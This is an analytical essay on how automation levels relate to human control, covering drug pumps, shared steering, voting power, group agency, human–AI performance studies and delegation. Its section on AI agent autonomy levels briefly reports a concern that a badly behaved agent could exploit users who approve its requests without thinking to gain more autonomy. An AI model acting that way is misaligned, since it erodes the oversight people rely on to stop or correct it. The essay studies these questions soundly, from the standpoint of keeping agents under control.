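The assumption that more automation means less human control comes in large part from the scales engineers use to grade automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and described ten levels of automation. At level 1, a person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Because the levels form a single line between these extremes, any increase in automation looks like a loss of human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calls the list "mind-limiting" and admits that one of his own textbooks contained the same line. He reports that Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

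Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can have a different level of automation in each, so the refinement replaces the single scale with four. If every function had ten levels, there would be 10,000 possible combinations, and we could rank only about 18% of randomly chosen pairs by overall automation without deciding how much each function matters.

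The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades cars from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. At level 4, the car drives itself in certain areas and weather. One level 4 car might let its passenger change the destination or make it pull over at any time, while another follows a fixed loop and has no controls inside. Both have the same grade because the grade depends on who does the driving.

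A shorter scale has three labels. A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for her approval, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while she watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if it acts without her. The last label has a second meaning. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, uses it for the highest of four levels of autonomy, while *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) uses it for the problems of operators who have lost touch with the process they supervise. Someone who approves every action without looking is in the loop by the first meaning but out of it by the second. The labels also don't specify which loop they refer to. For example, a tenant is in the loop that sets the temperature but not in the one that switches the boiler on and off.

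### One drug pump at ten levels

Suppose a nurse, Rosa, looks after a patient who gets morphine from a pump. The table applies Sheridan and Verplank's levels to one task, choosing and giving his next dose.

| Level | What the pump does | What the level leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; Rosa works out the dose and gives it by hand | How accurately she can do so |
| 2 | Lists every dose it could give | Whether she can tell which is right |
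| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Whether the right dose is among them |
| 4 | Suggests one dose | Whether she has grounds for preferring another |
| 5 | Gives the suggested dose if she approves | How long she has to consider it |
| 6 | Gives it unless she vetoes it within a set time | How long that time is, and where she is |
| 7 | Gives it, then tells her | Whether she can stop it or undo the effect |
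| 8 | Gives it, and tells her if she asks | Whether she knows when to ask |
| 9 | Gives it, and tells her if its program calls for a report | Which doses the program reports |
| 10 | Gives it and ignores her | Who set the program's limits, and how well |

At level 5, Rosa may have almost complete control. If she has one patient, knows his history and can refuse a dose, he gets only what she has judged to be right. But if she has 40 pumps and each needs her approval six times an hour, she gets a request every 15 seconds and will probably start approving them without looking, even though the pumps are still at level 5. Similarly, she has much more control over a level 6 pump that gives her ten minutes to veto a dose than over one that gives her five seconds while she is at the other end of the ward.

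A higher level of automation can even leave Rosa more control than a lower one. A level 7 pump might give a tenth of a dose at a time, report each tenth, and stop when she tells it to. A level 5 pump might request approval once, at the start of the night, for everything it will give until morning. With the level 7 pump, Rosa has more control over how much morphine the patient gets.

The level also depends on whose control we are asking about. Many hospitals use pumps that let patients trigger doses of pain relief. Shneiderman says these pumps typically give no further dose for 6 to 10 minutes after each one, and limit the total over 1 to 4 hours. During the lockout, the pump does not respond to the patient, as at level 10, but it works exactly as the doctor who set the lockout intended. The patient has not clearly lost control either. Like the passenger whose self-driving car stopped on the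 motorway when she told it to, he might be worse off with a machine that carried out every command.

### Separating automation from control

Shneiderman replaces the single line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and claims that good design can achieve high levels of both. A phone camera sets its own aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands, while its user frames the picture and can tap the screen to change the focus point. Most people get the picture they want more reliably this way than by setting everything themselves.

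Some devices, such as Shneiderman's examples of clocks, mousetraps and land mines, have little automation and also leave people little control. The land mine is particularly hard to reconcile with the assumption that the total amount of control is fixed. Someone who has buried a mine and left cannot choose who steps on it, but the mine only responds to pressure and has not gained the control that person lost, so the total can fall as well as rise.

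Shneiderman also describes four designs for pain relief. A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals, with little automation and little control for the patient. A more automated pump sets doses using the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, but it also gives him little control, and the sensors do not measure his pain. A trigger with a lockout gives him more control without much automation. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient presses a trigger, software sets a suitable dose, the pump explains its limits, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

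It is unclear whether the patient has more control in the preferred design than with the simpler trigger. He decides when to ask for a dose, but the software sets its size, and whether this gives him better control of his pain depends on how good the software is. Shneiderman has no measure to settle this and calls for research to develop one. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review that applies his scheme to teaching, links the control axis to a person's sense of agency. That is different from actual control, since someone who presses a disconnected "close door" button in a lift may feel in control of the doors.

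Placing human control on a single axis also hides the difference between being able to put a system into many states and being able to keep it in the desired one. Shneiderman warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation, and approves of the interlock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground. The interlock limits what a pilot can do but makes a safe landing more likely. His scheme shows that automation and control can rise together, but not how often they do. For example, he places the cars of 1980 high on human control and the self-driving cars of 2020 lower, and hopes that better designs will recover the loss by 2040.

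In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a machine's self-sufficiency, or ability to manage without help, from its self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers rarely used some of their abilities because a large team of engineers directed them closely to avoid an expensive failure. Making such a rover better at avoiding rocks takes no control away from the engineers if they can still tell it where to go. Only self-directedness reduces human control, and a scale of automation levels cannot separate it from self-sufficiency.

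They also object that the levels are not always in order. At level 8 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Rosa hears about a dose only if she asks, while at level 9, she hears about it only if the program calls for a report. If the program reports every dangerous dose, she may be better informed at level 9.

Bradshaw and colleagues cite a US Defense Science Board task force that unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the military's real problems. A mission consists of many functions, often simultaneous, and each can divide the work between people and computers differently. The finding concerned how to plan and buy equipment, so it doesn't show that automation never reduces human control.

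The scales mostly measure who does the work, and people can easily mistake a loss of work for a loss of control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility and "very little to do". Automation can also add work. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) point out in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* that operators of automated equipment have the extra task of monitoring it.

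Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that relied on one sensor. Shneiderman notes that the manual did not mention the system and that pilots were not trained to override it. With the same automation, pilots would have had more control if they had known about the system and how to switch it off.

### When the trade-off is real

There is nevertheless a trade-off between what a person's instructions settle and what they leave open. Suppose a pump can give 16 different doses, all equally likely, which amounts to 4 bits of variation. If Rosa chooses the exact dose, her instructions settle all 4 bits. If she chooses one of four ranges and the pump's program picks one of the four doses within it, she settles 2 bits and the program settles the other 2. In general,

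*H*(*O*) = *I*(*P*; *O*) + *H*(*O* | *P*)

where *H*(*O*) is the total variation in the outcome, *I*(*P*; *O*) is the part that the person's instructions settle, and *H*(*O* | *P*) is the part they leave to the machine or to chance. If the total stays the same, the machine can have more discretion only if the person's instructions settle less. This follows from the definitions, so no design can avoid it.

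But the total can change. A better pump might offer 64 doses, grouped into 16 ranges of four. Rosa would then settle 4 bits, as many as when she chose the exact dose on the old pump, and the program would settle the other 2.

It also matters which outcome we measure. If Rosa wants to keep the patient's pain at a tolerable level all night, she may succeed only because the program can vary the dose while she is busy elsewhere. She has less control over the doses and more control over the pain. (Di Nucci's control paradox, that we may lose control by the very means we use to increase it, begins from cases like this.)

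The trade-off is hardest to avoid when a machine makes more decisions than anyone can review. If Rosa needs 30 seconds to judge a dose properly, she can judge at most 120 an hour. That is half of the doses when the pumps send 240 requests an hour, and a quarter if they start adjusting doses twice as often. A clearer display might let her work faster, but a hospital can add pumps more easily than it can shorten the time she needs for each dose.

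Some automated systems must act too quickly for a person to intervene. Shneiderman accepts this for airbags, anti-lock brakes, implanted defibrillators and some defensive weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) make the same point about autonomous systems in general, and describe how pilots using autopilots came to set boundaries instead of carrying out every detail themselves.

However, a machine that acts too quickly for people to intervene has not always taken control from them, because they may never have had it. Before cars had airbags, drivers could not control how hard they hit the steering wheel in a crash. Likewise, Bradshaw and colleagues describe NASA software for distant spacecraft that acted on its own because signals took too long to travel to Earth and back. Even without the software, mission controllers could not have handled an urgent problem in time.

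Stock trading is a better example of a real loss of human control. Programs now make trades in a fraction of a second that people used to make, and nobody can approve each one without giving up the speed that made the programs worth using. Shneiderman mentions crashes in which high-frequency trading lost billions of dollars within minutes. This damage is easier to undo than Rosa's dose of morphine, since he adds that market managers can often repair it if they have good records of the trades.

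Automation can also reduce people's control over single decisions while increasing their control over the overall pattern. A hospital can lower the maximum dose on 40 wards by changing one setting on its pumps instead of retraining hundreds of nurses. But one person's mistake in that setting can affect every ward.

### Grading AI agents by the user's role

AI agents are software systems that use AI models to take actions, such as searching the web or running code, in pursuit of a task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade them by the role left to the user. They imagine someone asking an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

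- Level 1, operator: the user plans the research and calls on the agent for help, such as summarising a report.
- Level 2, collaborator: they divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent does most of the work and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something important.
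- Level 5, observer: the user can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level as a design decision separate from its capability, so a highly capable agent can be at level 1 and one that can only use a calculator can be at level 5. The levels measure more than permission, because a user who can take over an agent's work has a real means of controlling it. But they mainly cover intervention, which is only one aspect of control, and they describe the means of intervening without showing how well those means work. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 systems and noted that requiring users to watch an agent does not guarantee that they pay attention or have meaningful control.

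Level 4 has the same problem as Rosa's 40 pumps. Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without thinking, and that a badly behaved agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

They propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would have it try a set of tasks alone. An agent that reached the pass mark would count as level 5; otherwise, a user would give it progressively more help until it passed. The test can identify an agent that waits for approval, because it will make no progress until someone answers. But a clumsy agent that needed constant help would get a low level even if its user had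 no way to stop it, which is hard to reconcile with treating autonomy as separate from capability.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work for ExxonMobil companies, rate what an agent can do on one five-level scale and what an organisation allows it to do on another. They criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no way to assess capability or the consequences of choosing a level. The levels they allow depend partly on whether people can undo the agent's actions. An agent that changes stored code may qualify for a level that would be unsafe for one that sends commands to a chemical plant, because programmers can restore the earlier code.

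They describe the top three levels as successive transfers of control. People first supervise the agent while it works, then set its goals and limits beforehand, and finally delegate authority to it. People who set limits beforehand still have indirect control, but only over situations that the limits cover. The bottom of the scale has the ordering problem that Bradshaw and colleagues found in older scales. Agents at the lowest level carry out small tasks on request, while agents at the next level only give advice, and it is hard to see why advising is more autonomous than acting.

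On another recent scale, moving up a level can increase human control. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a scale by Mirsky in which a level 2 agent can complete well-defined subtasks by itself, while a level 3 agent can also recognise when a task is beyond its abilities and hand it to a person. The person may get little chance to correct the level 2 agent, because it does not recognise when it should stop.

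*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, gives each agent one of Feng and colleagues' levels. It separately records details including which actions need approval, whether the user can withdraw approval, how she can see what the agent is doing, and how she can stop it. These details describe a user's control much better than a level does, but they don't show how well she would use that control.

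An evaluator could measure that by borrowing Shepherd's idea of a success rate, planting 100 mistakes in an agent's work, and counting how many the user notices and corrects in time. A level 4 user who approves everything would score close to zero, while a level 5 user who reads the log carefully and has a fast off switch could at least stop some of the mistakes from doing harm.

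## Control held by several agents at once

Two friends in a sailing boat can share control of it in several ways. If they both push on the tiller, their inputs blend and together set the rudder's position. If one steers while the other handles the sails, they divide the functions between them. If they agree to change course only when both want to, each has a veto. If they belong to a racing crew whose decision rules sometimes settle on a course that neither of them would have chosen, the crew may be an agent in its own right.

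Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, in which a person and a computer are active at the same time, from trading it, in which they take turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines shared control more narrowly. It requires people and robots to act together in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone in ideal conditions. This excludes a computer that only gives warnings or advice, and a friend who reads the chart aloud. The definition suits engineers who build steering systems, but it also excludes someone who can veto a course without touching anything, so the wider sense is more useful here.

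### Blending two commands

Many robots and powered wheelchairs take a weighted average of a person's command and a computer's:

u = αh + (1 − α)m

Here *h* is the person's command, *m* is the command from the machine's own software, and *u* is what the machine does. The weight α runs from 0, where the person has no effect, to 1, where the software has none. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes the rule as a de facto standard. The remotely driven robot in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) used a fixed α of 0.5, which its designers took to mean that the operator and the software contributed equally.

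It is tempting to call α the person's share of control. But suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and the driver steers 10 degrees left while the software steers 10 degrees right. Either command alone would take the car safely round. With equal weights, the result is

u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

and the car drives straight into the obstacle. If it has to turn at least 6 degrees one way or the other to miss, it will crash for any α between 0.2 and 0.8. There are two safe routes and nothing safe in between, so a compromise is worse than letting either of them win.

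Trautman made this point about averaging in general, and *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) confirmed it in simulation. The simulated person and robot sometimes headed for opposite sides of an obstacle, and the blended command caused a collision even when the person's steering was nearly perfect. According to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), blending is still one of the most widely used methods, although it is prone to fail in cluttered places.

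A driver who knows the rule can compensate for the software's commands. Suppose he has half the weight and wants to go 10 degrees left while the software commands 10 degrees right. He can command 30 degrees left, and the average will be 10 degrees left, so he has complete control of the direction. With a weight of 0.2, he would have to command 90 degrees left, which is more than any ordinary steering system allows. If the software also corrects for his commands, both commands will grow until one reaches its limit. A driver with the same α can therefore have nearly complete control or none, depending on what he knows about the software, how far he can turn the wheel, and whether the software corrects for his commands.

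In practice, drivers rarely know what the software is commanding at each moment. Abbink and colleagues point out that averaging hides the software's activity unless the designers add feedback, and they think it gives the software final authority over steering. This may work well when the software is always reliable, but it causes trouble when the driver wants to overrule it. They favour haptic shared control, in which the driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel, and the wheel alone determines where the car goes. If the motor starts to pull right, the driver feels it before the car turns.

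In a simple model, we can treat the driver and the motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards the angle it is set to. If the driver's spring has stiffness *k* and the motor's has stiffness *s*, the wheel settles at

u = (kh + sm) / (k + s)

This is the averaging rule again, with α equal to *k*/(*k* + *s*). If both springs are equally stiff, the car still hits the obstacle. But the driver can now change α by tensing his arms. To get past on the left, he has to hold the wheel more than four times as stiffly as the motor does, which raises α above 0.8. Haptic control lets the driver feel the disagreement and gives him a quick way to override the motor, though the disagreement remains. Whether he is strong enough depends on how stiff the designers have made the motor.

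Abbink and colleagues admit that there is little solid evidence that sharing control works better than trading it. Researchers, including themselves, had mostly tested shared control in the conditions it was designed for. In one exception, drivers on busy expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul compared adaptive cruise control, which they had to switch off and on again as traffic slowed, with an accelerator pedal that pushed back as they got closer to the car ahead. They preferred the pedal, mainly because the switching annoyed them, but their preference doesn't show which system would have given them more control in an emergency.

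Hidden blending can sometimes increase a person's control. Researchers have tried surgical robots that move in time with a beating heart while showing the surgeon a still picture of it. The surgeon directs the cut, the software adds motion to match the heartbeat, and the instrument combines the two. She does not feel the software's contribution, but she can place the cut more accurately than if she had to follow the heart's motion herself. It helps that the added motion does not conflict with her aims, since she never wants the instrument to stay still while the heart moves.

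Trautman proposes that the software consider several possible paths and choose the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the driver. In the standard method, the software works out a single best path without considering what the driver wants, then averages it with the driver's input. Under Trautman's proposal, if the driver steered left, the software would probably drop its route to the right and look for a good one on the left. The driver would choose the side and the software the exact angle, so they would no longer compete over the same decision.

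### Dividing the functions

Ines and Paul have different functions at the glassworks furnace. Ines runs it but doesn't have the key to shut it down, and Paul has the key but can't read the gauge. A telephone would give them good joint control over whether the furnace is off when it needs to be, because Ines could tell Paul when to shut it down. How much control they have would depend on whether Paul answers, whether he believes her, and how quickly he reaches the switch.

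Modern armies divide the use of a weapon among many more people. Merel Ekelhof, who studies the law and practice of military targeting, argued in 2019 that control over an attack is distributed across the whole targeting process, and that critics who look only at the person releasing the weapon miss most of it. Suppose an air force plans to bomb a warehouse. An analyst identifies the building, a lawyer checks that the attack would be legal, a commander approves it, a planner chooses the bomb and the hour, and a pilot drops it through cloud without seeing the target. The pilot can turn back but cannot check what is in the warehouse, while the analyst may know what is in it without knowing when the attack will happen.

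Nyholm observes that when control is spread among several agents, many people may have a little of it while no one has maximal control. But hardly anyone has maximal control over anything, and no one having enough control would be more alarming.

Whether several agents together have enough control depends on the aim. Suppose the aim is to avoid bombing the wrong building, and each of five people has an even chance of noticing a mistake and can call off the attack. If they notice mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss one is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so together they have fairly good control. But if they all rely on the same mislabelled photograph, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and in the worst case the chance is one in two, the same as for one person.

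Each extra veto also makes it harder to carry out a sound attack. If each person wrongly stops one sound attack in ten, only 59% of such attacks get past all five people. The vetoes give the air force more control over not bombing but less over bombing. Dennett's definition of control includes both abilities, so whether this is a gain overall depends on how much each kind of failure matters.

So Nyholm's observation does not imply that the attack is out of control, but the people involved need good connections with each other and, as Chin and colleagues require, compatible goals. An analyst whose superiors judge her by the number of targets she finds has a reason to be less careful than the commander would like. The commander can correct this if she knows about it. She has more indirect control than anyone else in the process because she can question the others and send their work back.

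Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish an organisation's operators, who contribute directly to what it decides and does, from enablers such as designers and regulators, who make this possible. Replacing the analyst with software would remove an operator and add an enabler, the programmer. The programmer may have influenced hundreds of attacks, but she did her part months ago and cannot react to anything unusual about this warehouse, so someone else must be able to.

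### Votes and vetoes

Amos and Berta each own 49% of a company that runs a cable car, and Carla owns the remaining 2%. They vote by shareholding on whether to run it in high winds. If a motion needs 51% of the votes, any two of them can pass it and no one can pass it alone, so Carla has as much control over the decision as Amos or Berta despite her smaller share.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. For each voter, we count the winning groups that would lose if that voter left, then divide that count by the sum of the counts for all voters.

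| Votes needed | Groups that can pass a motion | Amos | Berta | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Any two, or all three | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 52% | Amos and Berta, with or without Carla | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 99% | All three together | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

If the requirement rises from 51% to 52%, Carla's share of the power falls from a third to zero, because she and Amos have only 51% between them. She still owns 2% of the company and votes, but her vote can no longer change any result. As with the driver's α, we cannot infer her share of the control from her share of the inputs.

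The index measures how the owners divide their power, but not how much power they have in total. It gives each owner a third at both the 51% and 99% thresholds, although their situations are quite different. At 51%, an owner who wants to run the cable car needs one ally. At 99%, she needs two, but she can stop it by herself. If the other two vote at random, her vote decides the result half the time at 51% and a quarter of the time at 99%.

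It also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If Amos and Berta are married and agree 19 times out of 20, Carla's vote matters only once in 20 motions, even at 51%. The same problem affects safety systems in which three computers vote on what to do. If two of them run the same program, they will make the same mistakes and outvote the third when it is right.

The index also leaves out who writes the motions. At level 5, Rosa's morphine pump needs her approval for each dose. Neither can give a dose alone, so the index assigns each half the power. But the pump chooses from 16 doses, and Rosa can only accept or refuse the one it suggests. If it suggests another after each refusal, she can keep refusing until it suggests the dose she wants, provided she has the time. If a refusal means the patient gets nothing for an hour, she may have to accept a dose she thinks is slightly wrong.

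### Whether a group can control what no member does

In one sense, a group can control what none of its members can control alone. Four people can carry a piano to any room in the house, although none of them could lift it alone. But each of them wants the piano moved, so we can describe this as four people jointly doing what they want. That description fits less well when a group does something that no member wants.

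The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents whose attitudes do not reduce to those of their members. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain that this is because a group's beliefs and intentions depend on its decision procedure as well as on what its members think. The group can therefore make decisions that no member directly supports.

Suppose three engineers run a dam. Under their rules, they release water only if the reservoir is dangerously full, the river below can take the extra flow, and the people downstream have been warned. They vote on each condition separately. Each engineer thinks a different condition fails and the other two hold, so every condition passes two to one and the gates open. If the engineers had voted directly on whether to open the gates, all three would have voted no.

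But members can control a decision that none of them supports. Each engineer belonged to two of the narrow majorities, so any of them could have kept the gates shut by changing one vote, though he would have had to guess how the others would vote and misreport what he believed.

With 300 engineers, nobody has this power. If a different hundred doubt each condition, every condition passes by 200 votes to 100, and at least 50 people would have to switch to defeat one. The gates therefore open against the wishes of all 300, each of whom doubts one condition. The group nevertheless seems to control the dam. If the reservoir fell, enough members would notice for the first condition to fail, and the gates would close. The procedure keeps the dam in the states its rules prescribe as the weather changes, much as a helmsman corrects for the wind.

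The board's control can fairly be described as joint control by its members, because all 300 presumably want the board to follow its rules even when they dislike the result. That description becomes less convincing as the members change. A hospital can keep a ward staffed through the night although every nurse goes home at the end of her shift, and it may do so for decades under rules that nobody now working there chose. This kind of control is more robust than any individual member's, but it still depends at each moment on someone being both required by the rules to act and able to do so.

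Groups can also lose control in a way that individuals seldom do. Chin and colleagues allow that a collective may set goals, but note that it may be unable to "come together" to choose them. Suppose three engineers must set the level of a reservoir. The first ranks the options high, medium, low; the second ranks them medium, low, high; and the third ranks them low, high, medium. A majority then prefers high to medium, medium to low, and low to high, so whatever level they set, two of the three will want to change it. Even with perfect gates, they would not control the reservoir, because as a group they have no settled level to aim for.

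Nyholm suggests that when an organisation keeps its AI systems working towards its own goals, we can see this as the group's self-control, and perhaps as a virtue. A hospital that let a diagnostic system stop serving the hospital's goals would then lack self-control, even if no doctor had been careless. The comparison is helpful as long as it is not used as an excuse. A hospital's self-control consists of particular arrangements, such as having someone read the error reports and giving someone the power to switch the system off, and we can check whether these exist.

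Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also usually assume that groups can respond to moral reasons, while autonomous machines cannot. The dam board partly supports this assumption. Its third condition makes it respond to the danger to people downstream, and its members could add a fourth if they saw another reason for caution. But the board responds only to reasons on its list. Even if all 300 engineers realised that a release would ruin a harvest, the gates would still open unless someone changed the rules.

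### How well people and AI systems do together

Two agents that share control of a task might do it better than either could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this for people and AI in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooling 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. They registered their plan in advance and collected 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

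The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, someone who cared only about the measured result would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

Effects varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, adding people made the results worse than leaving it alone (*g* = −0.54). Combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27). It seemed to improve performance on tasks such as writing or making images (0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes, that gain could have been due to chance. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

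In one of the experiments, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI system 73%, and together they scored 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the system again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion. They think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system.

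If people and the system made their mistakes independently, they would have disagreed about roughly 48% of the hotel reviews. If people also kept every answer on which the two agreed, they must have chosen correctly in about 60% of the disagreements to reach an overall score of 69%. They would have been right in about 69% of the disagreements if they had always deferred to the system. These people had complete control over which answer to give, and their choices made them less accurate than the system alone.

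This does not show that people should give up the final decision. The experiments tested measures such as accuracy and quality on set tasks, but a person may keep the final decision for other reasons, such as being able to stop a system that is pursuing the wrong goal. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing combinations of people and AI with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

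Most of the AI systems in those experiments came before the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code, but the same researchers have since found a loss with generative AI too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect either way when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which had suggested that the loss might be disappearing.

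The newer result needs some caution. Its less favourable comparison rests on only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes, which came from experiments that had also tested the AI system alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the systems tested are probably well behind current ones. If AI systems are now better than people at more tasks, the 2024 pattern suggests that leaving the final choice to people would cause larger losses.

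Dividing the functions looks more promising than letting one person make every final decision. By 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI systems in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could easily have been negative. By 2026 there were more experiments, and combinations of people and AI with some division of labour did significantly better than those without it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association. Experimenters may divide tasks that are easy to divide, and those tasks may suit such combinations for other reasons.

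The 2024 result may also reflect how little chance people had to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical participant did about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no way to tell when the AI system was wrong. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the stronger partner alone when people got this feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly worse when they did not (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

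The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI system explained its suggestions. The estimate for combinations was 0.3 with feedback, though it too could have been zero, and −0.31 without feedback. An explanation may make a suggestion more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need to see some results before they can tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Berger and colleagues found no experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain their better results.

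## Delegating a task while keeping control of it

Marta owns a bakery and is going abroad for a month, so she leaves her assistant, Tom, to run it. She tells him to have bread on the shelves every morning and not to lose money. He may choose the suppliers, but he may not borrow. She checks the takings every evening, and she can change her instructions by phone or ask her sister to replace him. She does none of the baking and makes few of the decisions, but she still controls the bakery.

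Marta has delegated the task. Someone who delegates a task gives it to another agent but keeps the power to set its aim, limit the means, check progress and take the task back. Marta and Tom need not act at the same time, unlike two friends with their hands on one tiller. Marta can be asleep while Tom bakes, because her control works through his.

The four powers depend on one another. If Tom could decide to turn the bakery into a bar, he would be running his own business on Marta's premises. Without limits on his means, he could mortgage the ovens to pay for flour. If Marta could not see the takings, she could still recall him, but she would not know when to. If she could not recall him, she would have transferred control to him for the month, even if she could see the takings. Each power also comes in degrees. If Tom can ruin the business in an afternoon and her sister needs three days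 to take over, Marta cannot replace him in time to save it.

Three of these powers resemble the political philosopher Robert Goodin's requirements for seeing to it that something happens, which *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) quotes. A person must satisfy herself that some process will bring about the result, check from time to time that it still works, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. She need not do the work herself. But if Marta forgot that she owned a bakery and bread still appeared every morning, she would not have seen to it that the bread was made. Goodin was describing responsibility, and his account does not include limits on the means. A delegator needs those limits too, because an agent can achieve exactly what she asked for and still do a great deal of damage in the process.

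### The control paradox

People often adopt a new technology to gain control over a task and then fear that it will take control away from them. Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, gave this pattern its name. The fear alone is not paradoxical, since a patient may have an operation to save his life and also fear that it will kill him. But Di Nucci makes a stronger claim, which van de Poel and Sand quote: "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it." For self-driving cars, the argument runs as follows:

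1. We want more control over whether people die on the roads.
2. Software is better at controlling cars than we are.
3. So we would have more control over road deaths if we let software drive.
4. Letting software drive means giving up control.
5. So, to gain control, we must give it up.

The conclusion is a contradiction only if we gain and give up the same control. But step 3 is about a result (the number of deaths), while step 4 is about a task (driving). Someone can give up direct control of a task and gain indirect control of its result, as the bad driver does when he hires a chauffeur.

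Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) had already taken a similar view in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, arguing that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear machines. They call delegation only "superficially paradoxical", because control is a capacity that people can have without doing any controlling, as Frankfurt's coasting driver does. People can also do the controlling without having control, like a security guard who watches the front door of a bank all night while thieves tunnel in from below. In their main example, the lights in a university corridor come on automatically when someone walks in. The staff have outsourced the switching, and they may have gained control over their energy use, because nobody can forget to turn the lights off.

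Separating the task from the result removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that a delegator has gained control of anything. If a car drives safely whatever its passengers want, they don't control their safety. A government that can decide how cautious the software must be may have some control over road deaths, but a passenger who can only type in an address has none, even if she is much less likely to die than when she drove herself. Step 3 is therefore true only of some people.

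In the argument, "we" also refers both to the people who gain control and to the people who lose it. A country may gain control over road deaths while each driver loses control over her own car. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio see that this matters, since they think the staff control the corridor lights if they helped decide to install them and could reverse the decision at a later meeting. If the university's administrators installed the lights without giving the staff a say, the staff do not control them, however well the lights suit them.

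Di Nucci extends the paradox to politics. According to The Living Library's description of his book, voters delegate power to representatives to be governed better but then feel powerless, which may help explain populism. He suggests that a better understanding of delegation could help. It would reassure voters who mistake a loss of direct control for a loss of all control. But voters who understand delegation well may still have good reason to complain, because each can vote out a representative only every few years, and only if many others agree.

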